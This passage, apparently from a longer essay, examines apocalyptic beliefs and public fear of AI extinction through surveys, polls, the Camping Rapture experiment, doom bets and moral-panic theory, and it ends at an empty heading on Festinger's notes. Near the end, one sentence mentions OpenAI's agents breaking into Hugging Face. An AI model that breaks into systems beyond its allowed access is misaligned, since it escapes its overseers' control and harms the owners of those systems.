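The most thorough survey of such beliefs mostly covers dangers other than AI. Billet, White and colleagues developed a 25-item questionnaire for *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (2026) through six pilot studies with 2,079 people in Canada and the United States. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan, then gave the questionnaire to 1,409 Americans in mid-2025. They recruited Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

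About a third of the 1,409 participants expected the world to end within their lifetime. The researchers sought religious variety in their sample, so this is not by itself a national estimate. StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that in national polls, 29% to 39% of Americans say they are living in the end times. Those figures are close, but people can believe they are living in the end times without expecting to see the end themselves.

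Each participant then considered one randomly chosen kind of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. They rated how severe it was and how much of it they could tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme action against it, such as spending 10% of national income, imposing martial law or overthrowing the government. The questionnaire measures five dimensions of belief, and different dimensions were associated with different answers.

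| Dimension | What it measures | Answers of people with high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | How soon the end will come | Rated risks as more severe and supported extreme action more |
| Human cause | Whether people will bring it about | Rated risks as more severe |
| Divine cause | Whether God or another supernatural force will | Supported extreme action less |
| Personal control | How much influence the person feels over it | Tolerated more risk and supported extreme action more |
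| Emotional valence | Whether the end will turn out to be good | Tolerated more risk and supported extreme action more |

The first row contradicts the common idea that people who expect the end soon stop caring about the future. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the last row puzzled the researchers, since someone who welcomes the end has little reason to prevent a disaster. Religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking did not explain it. Billet suggested to the broadcaster DW that people who think their own actions matter, and who expect a utopia afterwards, can bear threats that distress others. That would explain why they tolerate risk, but not why they would accept martial law to reduce it.

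StudyFinds reports that these beliefs explained about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were and 16% of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate, but gives no figure for extreme action. The 15% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39, which is respectable for a survey but leaves most of the variation unexplained. Political conservatism explained less than 6% of the variation in end-of-world beliefs, not in attitudes to risk, so StudyFinds is wrong to compare that figure with the 15%.

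Part of the link may also be circular, since believing that humans will soon destroy the world nearly implies believing that nuclear war or pandemics are severe risks. The study provides very little evidence about fear of AI in particular, because it covered five kinds of risk and only about 280 people considered technology, a category that included disinformation as well as AI. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that Canadians thought about the end in similar ways, but the team did not test whether this affected their response to risks.

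### How many expect AI to do it

Polls since late 2025 put the share of Americans who worry about AI destroying humanity between 27% and 73%, and much of the difference seems to come from the questions. The lowest figure is from Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, which reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled in May and June thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. The highest is from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports that 73% of those polled in late September were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. People can be concerned about something they think is very unlikely, so the two figures don't conflict.

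The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that in a Politico poll in the week after Coxon's thread, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. It is unclear what probability people meant by "moderate". Even polls that ask how likely this outcome is get very different answers. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, about twice the share in a later poll of voters.

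Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that comparable long-run polling on AI is rare, which makes it hard to measure the effect of any one model or warning. YouGov, however, has repeated one question. In 2023, it found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026 this concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same releases and accidents, so people's politics must affect how they react to them.

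In the poll that Jain describes, voters who thought extinction likely were hardly more likely than voters in general to rank AI as a top issue. Of the 27% who thought extinction likely, roughly one in thirteen put AI among their top two issues, compared with 6% of all voters, or about one in seventeen. The first ratio is very rough because it depends on the small difference between two rounded figures, the 27% who thought extinction likely and the 25% who thought so but left AI off their list. Jain thinks that the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then move quickly.

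People do favour action when a pollster suggests it. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% to continue, and 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not to stop it. This fits Billet and colleagues' results, but agreeing to a proposal in a survey commits respondents to nothing. The main questions in these polls also gave no date, so many respondents may think AI will destroy humanity long after they are dead, which would make it reasonable to worry more about prices.

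### When the public expects it

A Swedish survey did ask about dates. For *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza invited a random sample of 4,046 adults, and 1,026 answered between June and October 2024. Respondents said whether AI would bring about each of six changes, and those who said yes chose a period, from less than one year to more than twenty. The table adds up the answers across periods.

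| Change brought by AI | Within 10 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57.3% | 25.3% | 17.4% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 27.8% | 13.1% | 59.1% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 27.8% | 10.9% | 61.3% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 20.2% | 20.1% | 59.7% |
| AI doing all jobs as well as humans | 13.1% | 15.2% | 71.6% |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | 9.5% | 24.5% | 66.1% |

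About one Swede in ten expected an uncontrollable superintelligence within a decade, and most expected a medical advance. An uncontrollable machine need not kill everyone, and a medical breakthrough would fall far short of ending disease, so neither expectation quite amounts to apocalypse or salvation. Oddly, more people expected the superintelligence at some point than expected AI to do every job as well as a person, though some may have been thinking of jobs such as nursing. Expert surveys show a similar inconsistency between forecasts for tasks and for occupations.

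Hopes and fears often went together. Fors Connolly and colleagues sorted respondents by their pattern of answers into optimists (47%), sceptics (11%) and an ambivalent group (42%). Most of the ambivalent group expected medical breakthroughs, and most also expected mass unemployment and a superintelligence out of control. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly tended to expect superintelligence later, but the correlation was weak (0.14).

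Three-quarters of the people invited did not reply, and those who did may be more interested in AI than the rest. Respondents also had to choose between "will" and "will not", so anyone who thought an event had a 40% chance presumably counts as "never". Above all, the answers are from 2024, and opinion in Sweden may have shifted since then, as it has among American liberals.

### Five dollars now or five hundred after the Rapture

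Harold Camping, a Californian radio host, announced that the Rapture would happen on 21 May 2011 and that God would destroy the world on 21 October, after five months of horror for everyone left behind. His network, Family Radio, spent tens of millions of dollars publicising the date. Anyone who believed him would have no use for money after 21 May, whether in heaven or on earth. Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) realised in *The Economics of Faith* that this gave them a way to measure belief in his prediction.

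Less than two weeks before the date Camping had predicted, researchers outside his Bible class asked his followers to choose between $5 that day and various sums, up to $500, in four weeks. Each participant marked every later sum they preferred to the $5. The researchers tossed coins to decide whether the choice would count. If it did, they drew a ball with a sum on it. If the participant had marked that sum, they wrote a cheque for it dated four weeks ahead. Otherwise, they wrote one for $5 payable at once. Participants could not influence which ball came up, so they did best by marking only and all the sums they preferred. Someone who only pretended to believe would give up a chance of several hundred dollars, and could not impress anyone by doing so because the choice was private.

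Of 23 followers, 22 refused every later sum, and one would wait only for $200 or more. The researchers offered the same choice to 29 Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ to return soon but set no date. The median Adventist considered $7 in four weeks as good as $5 now.

This gives an estimate of how strongly the followers believed the prophecy. If an ordinary person values $7 in four weeks the same as $5 now, a four-week delay reduces the value of money by about 29%, so $500 in four weeks is worth about $357 now. A follower who prefers $5 now must think there is at most a 5 in 357 chance, or 1.4%, that the world will still exist in four weeks, and so must be at least 98.6% sure of the prophecy. Most of the followers had also said that they were certain.

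The sample is very small, and about half the people approached dropped out after reading the consent form. Some refused because the draw looked like gambling or because it was the Sabbath, which suggests that the strictest believers were the most likely to decline. Followers may also have preferred cash now because they distrusted the researchers' cheques, although the Adventists evidently trusted them. Augenblick and colleagues also varied the chance that the choice would count, from 6% to 50%, to see whether belief weakened when acting on it meant giving up more money on average. It did not, but they did not test sums as large as $500,000.

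The experiment worked because the believers were almost certain and the date was days away. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance over ten years, as Hubinger did, should value money four weeks ahead almost the same as everyone else does, so the same offer could not show whether that person's stated belief was sincere.

### Betting on the end of the world

In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 in a bet on whether AI outside human control will end the world by 1 January 2030. If it has not, Yudkowsky will owe Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. Caplan paid first because Yudkowsky could not collect after the world ended. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the full terms, under which Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth.

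Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believed. The bet, apparently at even odds, is also a thirteen-year loan to him at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which he does not repay if everyone is dead. If a dollar in 2030 is worth as much to him as a dollar in 2017, the bet only makes sense for him if he puts the chance of doom above 50%. If later money is worth 2% less to him for each year he waits, the threshold is about 35%, and at 5.5% it is zero. However likely he thought doom was, an ordinary loan at a lower rate would have suited him better, because he would not have to repay that either if everyone died. Caplan himself regards the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%. The sum is also small, and the terms include a statement, presumably half a joke, that Yudkowsky strongly prefers the world to survive and is trying to exploit Caplan's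 record of winning his bets.

Greg Colbourn, an investor, has staked more. In spring 2024 a donor called Vasco gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. In return, Colbourn promised to pay Vasco back €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. At the time Colbourn expected AGI within five years and thought there was about a 90% chance it would mean doom. In the discussion under *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, a critic argued on the same grounds that Colbourn would have done better to borrow the money and repay about €15,000.

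Colbourn replied that banks refuse him because he has no steady income, and that his major motive was "signalling", to show that he was serious. He also hoped his investments would more than double if humanity survived. His median date for extinction was slightly after the deadline, so he expected to lose a little on the bet. This is good evidence that Colbourn cares about stopping AI, but weaker evidence of the probability he gives to extinction by the 2027 deadline. Vasco calculated that he needed about 60% of the repayment to come out ahead, so his gain depended on Colbourn's honesty as well as on human survival.

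Colbourn has since accepted Caplan's terms as well, taking $250 now for $500 in 2030. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026), Caplan writes that he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years, and that they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. This is a fair challenge to anyone who is nearly certain of doom, but it has little force against someone who puts the risk at 10% over ten years. That is about 1% a year, so a 7% loan costs that person about as much as a 6% loan costs anyone else. People who think they can still prevent the disaster may also prefer to spend their money on doing so, as Colbourn did.

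Bets on rapid progress are easier to arrange than bets on doom, because the winner will be alive to collect. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 that American output per person would grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side breaks even if the chance is 20%, so they presumably think it is higher and their opponents think it is lower. But if they win, they will probably live in a much richer country and value the money less, so they may need to be somewhat more confident than 20% for the bet to be worth it. Promises of abundance depend on growth that fast, though a person could expect it and still be frightened.

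### Changing plans

The Camping followers who talked to Augenblick and colleagues refused cheques, and several also said they were making large financial decisions because of the date. The press reported that some believers spent their savings or closed their businesses.

A few people have changed their lives because of predicted dates for AI. Alice Blair, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Forbes in 2025 that she had left partly because she feared AGI might kill her before she could graduate. She took a job at the Center for AI Safety. That year Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, told The Atlantic that he was not saving for retirement because he did not expect the world to be around. Others have protested, including Guido Reichstadter, who went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in September 2025, though he was responding to a danger he thought already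 present rather than to a particular year.

Ray Kurzweil is the best-known person to act on a hopeful prediction. For decades he has taken large numbers of supplements every day to live until medicine can extend life faster than people age, which he expects around 2030. The young doctors who avoided radiology after Hinton's forecast also acted on hope, if a prediction of better machines counts as hopeful. Those who liked their other speciality lost little, but the shortage of radiologists suggests that some gave up a good job unnecessarily.

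In most of these cases, the reasons are hard to separate. A student who leaves university for a job in AI safety may be afraid, ambitious or bored, and one who leaves to start an AI company may be acting on a prediction for 2027 or may want the money. Coxon gave up shares when he resigned, but he could object to what Anthropic was doing without expecting AI to kill anyone by the end of the decade.

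Such cases also do not show how common it is for people to act on these predictions, because journalists are more likely to write about a student who drops out than an equally frightened one who sits the exam. A survey could measure this by asking people what date they expect the end or rescue to come and what they have done about their savings, studies or work. It would preferably include a comparison group, since many people drop out of university or neglect their pensions for reasons unrelated to AI.

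## Whether fear of AI is a moral panic

Most people who tell pollsters that AI could destroy humanity carry on much as before, but some critics still consider this fear excessive and call it a moral panic. In ordinary arguments, people who use the phrase mean little more than "calm down". Sociologists use it for a particular kind of public alarm, and fear of AI has only some of its features.

### What sociologists mean by the term

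Stanley Cohen made the term "moral panic" famous with *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of how Britain reacted to seaside fights between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. In Cohen's account, which Garland quotes in *On the concept of moral panic* (2008), people come to see a condition, event or group as a threat to society's values and interests, and the mass media describe it in a stereotyped way. "Editors, bishops, politicians and other right-thinking people" take a moral stand, and experts announce diagnoses and solutions. The authorities find ways of coping or, more often, fall back on old ones. Then the threat fades, or gets worse and becomes more visible. People may forget the episode, or it may lead to new laws. Cohen called the people blamed "folk devils".

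The usual criteria come from the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda. Garland summarises them:

- Concern: some reported conduct or event makes people anxious.
- Hostility: people treat those responsible as folk devils.
- Consensus: the reaction is broad and unified.
- Disproportion: people exaggerate the extent of the conduct or the threat.
- Volatility: the alarm appears suddenly and can vanish as quickly.

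Garland thinks this list omits two things that mattered to Cohen: the reaction is moral, with soul-searching about the state of society, and people treat the problem as a symptom of something larger.

Goode and Ben-Yehuda (2009), in *Moral Panics*, give the example of the "white slave" scare in the United States. In the early twentieth century, newspapers and novels warned that Asian conspirators were kidnapping young white women and forcing them into prostitution. In 1910 Congress passed the Mann Act, which made it a crime to help or entice women to cross state lines for prostitution. They report that nobody found a case of such a kidnapping in that period.

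### The cycle of technology panics

Many alarms are about a new technology rather than a group of people. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, the psychologist Amy Orben (2020) compares researchers who study them to Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to push the same boulder uphill for ever. One of her examples is the paediatrician Mary Preston, who studied hundreds of American children in 1941 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Orben's cycle has four stages:

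1. **Panic creation.** A technology becomes popular. People assume that it will change society whatever they do, and blame it for a trend that already worries them, as Americans blamed television for teenage violence.
2. **Political outsourcing.** Politicians gain from looking concerned, and they pass the search for answers to scientists.
3. **Wheel reinvention.** Scientists have no theory carried over from earlier technologies, so they ask again whether the new one is addictive or makes children violent. They begin by treating all users alike, and only later study how people differ.
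4. **No progress, then a new panic.** Research is too slow to guide policy. Another technology becomes popular and the worry moves to it.

Worries about children who grow attached to chatbots fit this cycle well. The fear of extinction does not, because scientists and company heads raised it and asked politicians to act, which reverses the second stage. It also concerns future systems, so a newer model is more likely to revive the fear than to replace it.

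Orben does not conclude that governments should ignore such worries. She cites David Collingridge's argument that by the time a technology's harms are obvious, it is too entrenched to control easily. She rejects blanket precaution as extreme, but accepts that policy on new technology will always be something of a gamble.

### Concern, hostility, consensus and volatility

Fear of AI meets the criterion of concern, at least in polls, although few voters rank AI among their top issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns about extinction have not mobilised people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. There can still be a moral panic when people carry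 on as normal. In *Moral panics and disproportionality*, Goode objects to critics who expect the public to behave like people trapped in a burning building.

The folk devils are harder to identify. AI companies are an obvious candidate, since Jacob Coxon accused two of them of gambling with people's lives, but they hope to be worth a trillion dollars, and Garland's folk devils are marginal outsiders. *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech* (Hansen, 2026), a study of Fox News, examines a more typical hostility. It describes "red-techno scares" in which the feared harm is political bias and censorship.

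People who warn about AI can become folk devils too. Marcus disagrees with Coxon about extinction, but he complains that people apparently on the political right lied about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Goode and Ben-Yehuda's first historical case is a far worse attack on people who expected the end of the world. In 1893 the preacher Antonio Conselheiro founded a religious community at Canudos, in north-eastern Brazil, where thousands of followers awaited the Day of Judgement. As far as anyone could tell, they broke no criminal law, but landowners wanted their workers back and newspapers reported on the settlement daily. In 1897 the army destroyed the settlement and killed thousands of people.

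Fear of AI certainly has the moral side that Garland looks for. Cohen's account of moral panics also includes bishops, and Pope Leo XIV has published *Magnifica Humanitas*, a 40,000-word letter to the Church. In *Moral Panic, Moral Imagination*, Watters explains that he named himself after a nineteenth-century pope who defended factory workers, partly to challenge digital technology and AI. She wonders what people who answer every criticism of technology with "moral panic" make of him.

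There is little consensus about the danger of AI. American liberals worry much more than conservatives about AI ending humanity, and prominent AI researchers contradict each other in public. *The Digital Construction of Artificial Intelligence as a Crime Threat* (2026), a study of YouTube comments, found the language of moral panic, but also 50 comments that played it down, 28 with jokes and only 3 with reasoned argument. Garland thinks unified reactions have become rare since the 1960s because there are more media outlets and more people willing to defend the accused. Goode and Ben-Yehuda allow a panic to affect only part of society, which makes the consensus criterion easy to meet, since any group that shares an alarm agrees about it.

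Public talk about extinction has risen and fallen quickly. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy argued in *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* that people had moved on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. Less than six months later, Coxon's thread brought the subject back. But attention to real dangers also comes and goes, and people mostly discuss floods after one has happened. The fear of AI returned after several incidents involving AI agents, so its return was not simply a change of mood.

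Garland distinguishes moral panics, in which people disapprove of a threat to their values, from reactions to material hazards such as nuclear accidents and global warming, in which people are afraid and uncertain. Scientific disputes matter more in reactions to hazards, and there need not be a folk devil. The fear that AI will kill everyone fits mostly in this second category, though Garland warns that reactions to hazards often end with people questioning how we live.

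Critics can avoid the problem of the missing folk devil by calling the fear a "technopanic", as Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) do in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*. The definition they use covers any intense public, political and academic response to new technology, even technology that really is dangerous, so a fear can meet it without being exaggerated.

### Disproportion needs a measure of the danger

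The argument that fear of AI is a moral panic depends on showing that the fear is disproportionate to the threat. Goode and Ben-Yehuda cite the sociologist Barry Glassner, who found that road rage attracted more public concern than drunk driving in the United States. Road rage killed a couple of dozen motorists a year, while drunk driving killed about 16,000 people. The death counts make that disproportion clear, but deaths from a future superintelligence can't be counted.

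Whether fear of AI is a moral panic depends on how likely AI is to cause human extinction, and the possible answers range enormously. With about eight billion people alive, a one in ten million chance of extinction means 800 expected deaths. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% in the next decade means over 800 million. The present level of alarm would be excessive at the first probability and inadequate at the second. Calling this fear a moral panic assumes that the probability is low, so the label cannot be evidence that it is.

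The dispute lacks an estimate of the risk that does not come from either side. Surveys of AI researchers do not provide one, because the researchers' judgement is itself in dispute. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) mentions a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the risk of outcomes such as extinction from human-level AI at 5%. Believers will treat that figure as expert opinion, while sceptics will take it as a sign that the panic has reached the experts.

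In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) tries to weaken the case for danger by examining each step from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment, in which the machine's goals turn out to be deadly for people. But El Louadi also exaggerates the fear, making it look more disproportionate. The paper describes both AI 2027 and Yudkowsky and Soares's book as asserting that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade, although AI 2027 has an ending in which people survive and the book does not commit to a year.

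In *AI going rogue*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed the assumptions behind warnings of extinction. According to Human-IST's short summary, also titled *AI going rogue* (2026), they examined 81 peer-reviewed papers and found bold claims that often lacked support, including speculative calculations of tipping points. This is good evidence that much of the academic literature is weak. It is less useful for judging the size of the danger, since people can argue badly for something true, and much of the debate takes place outside peer-reviewed journals.

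The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that people do not need a precise estimate of a disaster's probability, because the worse the disaster would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals in cold weather. NASA's managers aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the actual risk nearer one in 100. For AI, Price suggests a standard at least as strict as commercial aviation's, which he puts at roughly one serious accident per ten million flights. Under that standard, people would need the same level of confidence to dismiss the danger of AI.

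The obvious objection to Price's principle is that a sufficiently terrible story could justify banning anything. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny, but this helps only if those estimates are credible, which the critics deny. His principle gives a strong reason to investigate the danger but no guidance on how frightened the public should be in the meantime.

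Garland describes how Philip Jenkins, who had written several books on moral panics, set out to debunk the alarm about child pornography on the internet but concluded that the problem was real and neglected. Garland calls the opposite mistake to a moral panic "denial", another of Cohen's terms, meaning the absence of a reaction that the facts call for.

### Railways, electricity and the Large Hadron Collider

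Fear of AI differs in kind from the earlier fears that the venture capitalist Sarah Guo mentioned at a New York Times conference. She said that people had once expected trains, electricity and much else to bring about the apocalypse, which would mean that people who fear AI are repeating an old mistake. Arguing from history in this way is a common shortcut.

Victorian doctors suggested in medical journals that the speed and jolting of trains could injure the brain and drive passengers mad. Newspapers wrote about violent railway madmen, and some by-laws confined insane passengers to a separate carriage. The doctors were wrong, but they feared only for individual passengers. New Yorkers who feared electricity had better reason. In 1889 they watched a lineman, John Feeks, die on overhead wires that should have carried only a low voltage, and they demanded that companies bury the cables. Thomas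 Edison also campaigned against alternating current, with public electrocutions of animals, but he sold a rival system.

Neither group seems to have expected the end of the world. In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor looks for popular fears of that kind from the period when trains and electric light spread, and finds none. The closest was the worry that coal would run out and industrial civilisation would end, which intellectuals discussed but the public mostly ignored.

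The Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes particles together, provoked predictions of the end of the world. In 2008 a man in Hawaii who had worked in nuclear medicine sued to stop it, claiming that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN, the laboratory that built it, replied that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth with more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying it. Physicists overwhelmingly agreed. It was fair to call the fear disproportionate because the danger could be judged by evidence that did not depend on public mood.

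The feared harm from AI is as large as in the collider case, but AI's builders do not agree that it is safe. Price notes that there are major figures on both sides, and that Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who has warned about extinction, is far from a fringe figure. No one has found a reassurance for AI comparable to the cosmic-ray argument for the collider.

### Why the apocalypse keeps changing

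However, Landau-Taylor describes a long series of earlier predictions of technological apocalypse, many of which also had distinguished supporters. In the early 1930s Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, chiefly from the air. Bombers did destroy whole cities in that war, but civilisation survived. In 1968 the zoologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in the 1970s. In the 1980s scientists warned that soot from burning cities would block the sun after a nuclear war, a theory that Landau-Taylor says has held up poorly.

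Landau-Taylor thinks these fears have a common social cause. Before 1914, many people in the West believed that humanity was steadily progressing. The world wars destroyed that belief, and since then, Landau-Taylor argues, the mainstream view has been that people are bound to destroy themselves with technology. As a result, he writes, "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply", so whenever one apocalypse goes out of fashion there is an audience for the next.

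In his account, the same thing happens each time. Serious thinkers describe something that could destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Some of them then present a vivid story in which this happens within a decade or two, and journalists and activists repeat it without the caveats. The public waits twenty or thirty years and gradually loses interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument.

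This describes the reporting of AI 2027 rather well, but Landau-Taylor's history does not measure public demand for such stories. It also groups false alarms with dangers that people reduced. He notes that wealthy countries made industry clean up its pollution in the 1970s and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Nuclear weapons still exist. A shared appetite for doom could explain why millions of people listen to a warning, but it is weak evidence about whether a particular machine is dangerous. He accepts this, and recommends judging each prediction on its technical merits.

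His more useful point is that showing a catastrophe is possible in principle does not show that it will come soon. He thinks people who warn about AI keep skipping this step. In April 2026 he wrote that current technology did not seem especially close to destroying civilisation. Forecasters have since brought their dates forward, but they relied on METR's estimates of how fast AI is improving, which do not address whether it will kill anyone.

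### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics object to extinction warnings because of their effect on public debate, even if nobody panics. Price recounts a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *From moral panic to pragmatic governance* (2026) similarly calls for practical policy on jobs, education and ethics.

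Marcus argues that a decade of "Doomer" talk has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, and that this concentration of power is itself dangerous. He adds that none of the safety research Doomers have funded has produced a working solution to the main problem. Tenbarge says that such warnings terrify the public while people suffer from AI's pollution, disinformation and tools that make fake nude images. After she shared a sceptical post about Coxon, many anxious readers messaged her.

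Part of this charge can be tested. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence, a second read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they all sounded alike.

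Participants then rated whether AI could cause a range of harms and benefits, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. If existential warnings distract people from immediate harms, those who read them should have rated those harms lower. The table shows how average ratings changed among people who read the existential headlines. The adjusted p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large by luck alone, after accounting for the number of tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

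| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
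| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm and, if anything, slightly more worried about immediate harm. The only sign that they distracted people from immediate harm is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not reappear in the larger third study. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

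*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, takes this as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far. Participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, so the experiments cannot show what years of this coverage do. The critics could also be right even if one worry does not displace another in a reader's mind, because front pages, research budgets and legislators' time are limited, and a hearing about extinction may take the place of one about fake nude images. Hoes and Gilardi did not measure that, or whether warnings enrich AI companies. Their results do count against the simplest version of the charge, that frightening people about extinction makes them care less about everything else.

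### Excitement as a panic in reverse

Orben notes that extreme utopian and dystopian views of a technology differ in direction but not in degree, because both assume it will affect everyone in the same way. When the internet spread, some people expected it to educate every child and others expected it to expose every child to violence. If fear of AI can be judged a panic, excitement about it should be judged by the same standard.

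Hope seems more widespread than fear in Sweden, where far more people expected medical breakthroughs from AI than expected an uncontrollable superintelligence. Enthusiasts have their own folk devils in the "doomers" who want to slow development, and their mood is also volatile, as the disappointment over GPT-5 showed. But they lack a consensus. A moral panic also needs a threat, so the term fits enthusiasts only if they feel threatened by the people holding AI back. Otherwise, a speculative bubble is a closer comparison.

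Hope for AI is also hard to call disproportionate, since nobody has an independent estimate of how much good AI will do. But some hopes can be checked sooner than the fear of extinction, and the results so far are mixed. Geoffrey Hinton expected too much of AI in radiology, while the forecasters Epoch AI surveyed underestimated the leading AI companies' revenue.

Excitement could also be a form of denial. Garland lists Cohen's three kinds of denial: nothing happened, something happened but it is not what you think, and what happened was not really bad. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an enthusiast could have said that the story was false, that the break-in was a fault in the test rather than misbehaviour by the AI, or that it did little harm. Any of these might be a reasonable reading of the facts, so calling someone a denier requires as much evidence about the danger as accusing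 someone of panic.

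## What believers do when a date passes

Religious groups have long had ways of explaining why a predicted event did not happen. The best-known study of such groups is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. It describes a small group near Chicago that expected a great flood on 21 December 1954, and it reports that when the flood did not come, members believed more firmly than before and went looking for converts. Most later studies found other reactions, though many people still think believers usually react this way. A researcher who read Festinger's private papers now argues that the Chicago group did not react this way either.

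### The theory and the flood

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with each other or with the facts, and people try to reduce it. When a predicted date for the end of the world passes, a believer can do this by dropping the belief, but someone who quit a job because of it would then have to admit quitting for nothing. Festinger and his colleagues thought such people would keep the belief and try to win converts, because a belief seems more likely to be true when more people share it.

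They expected this only under certain conditions. Paraphrased from St. Mary's University's *American Millennialism, Millerites, and Cognitive Dissonance*, a set of course notes, these are:

1. The belief affects how the believer behaves.
2. The believer has committed to it in a way that is hard to undo.
3. The belief is specific enough for events to disprove it.
4. Events do disprove it, and the believer recognises this.
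5. The believer has the support of other people.

Dorothy Martin, a housewife whom the book calls Marian Keech, led the group. She believed that beings from other planets sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. According to these messages, a flood would devastate North America, and flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's student health service, and his wife Lillian. The university dismissed him that December for promoting Martin's teachings too aggressively.

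The three psychologists and several paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe. Members practised a password ("I left my hat at home"), prepared stamped envelopes as passports and removed all metal from their clothes. On the night of 20 December they gathered at Martin's house, and several times she sent them outside to meet a saucer. Early the next morning she received a new message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members had refused most interviews before, but now they telephoned the newspapers themselves. On Christmas Eve they sang carols outside in case the saucers were only late. Festinger and his colleagues took the calls to the press as their main evidence that the group had started to look for converts.

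### What the researchers' notes show

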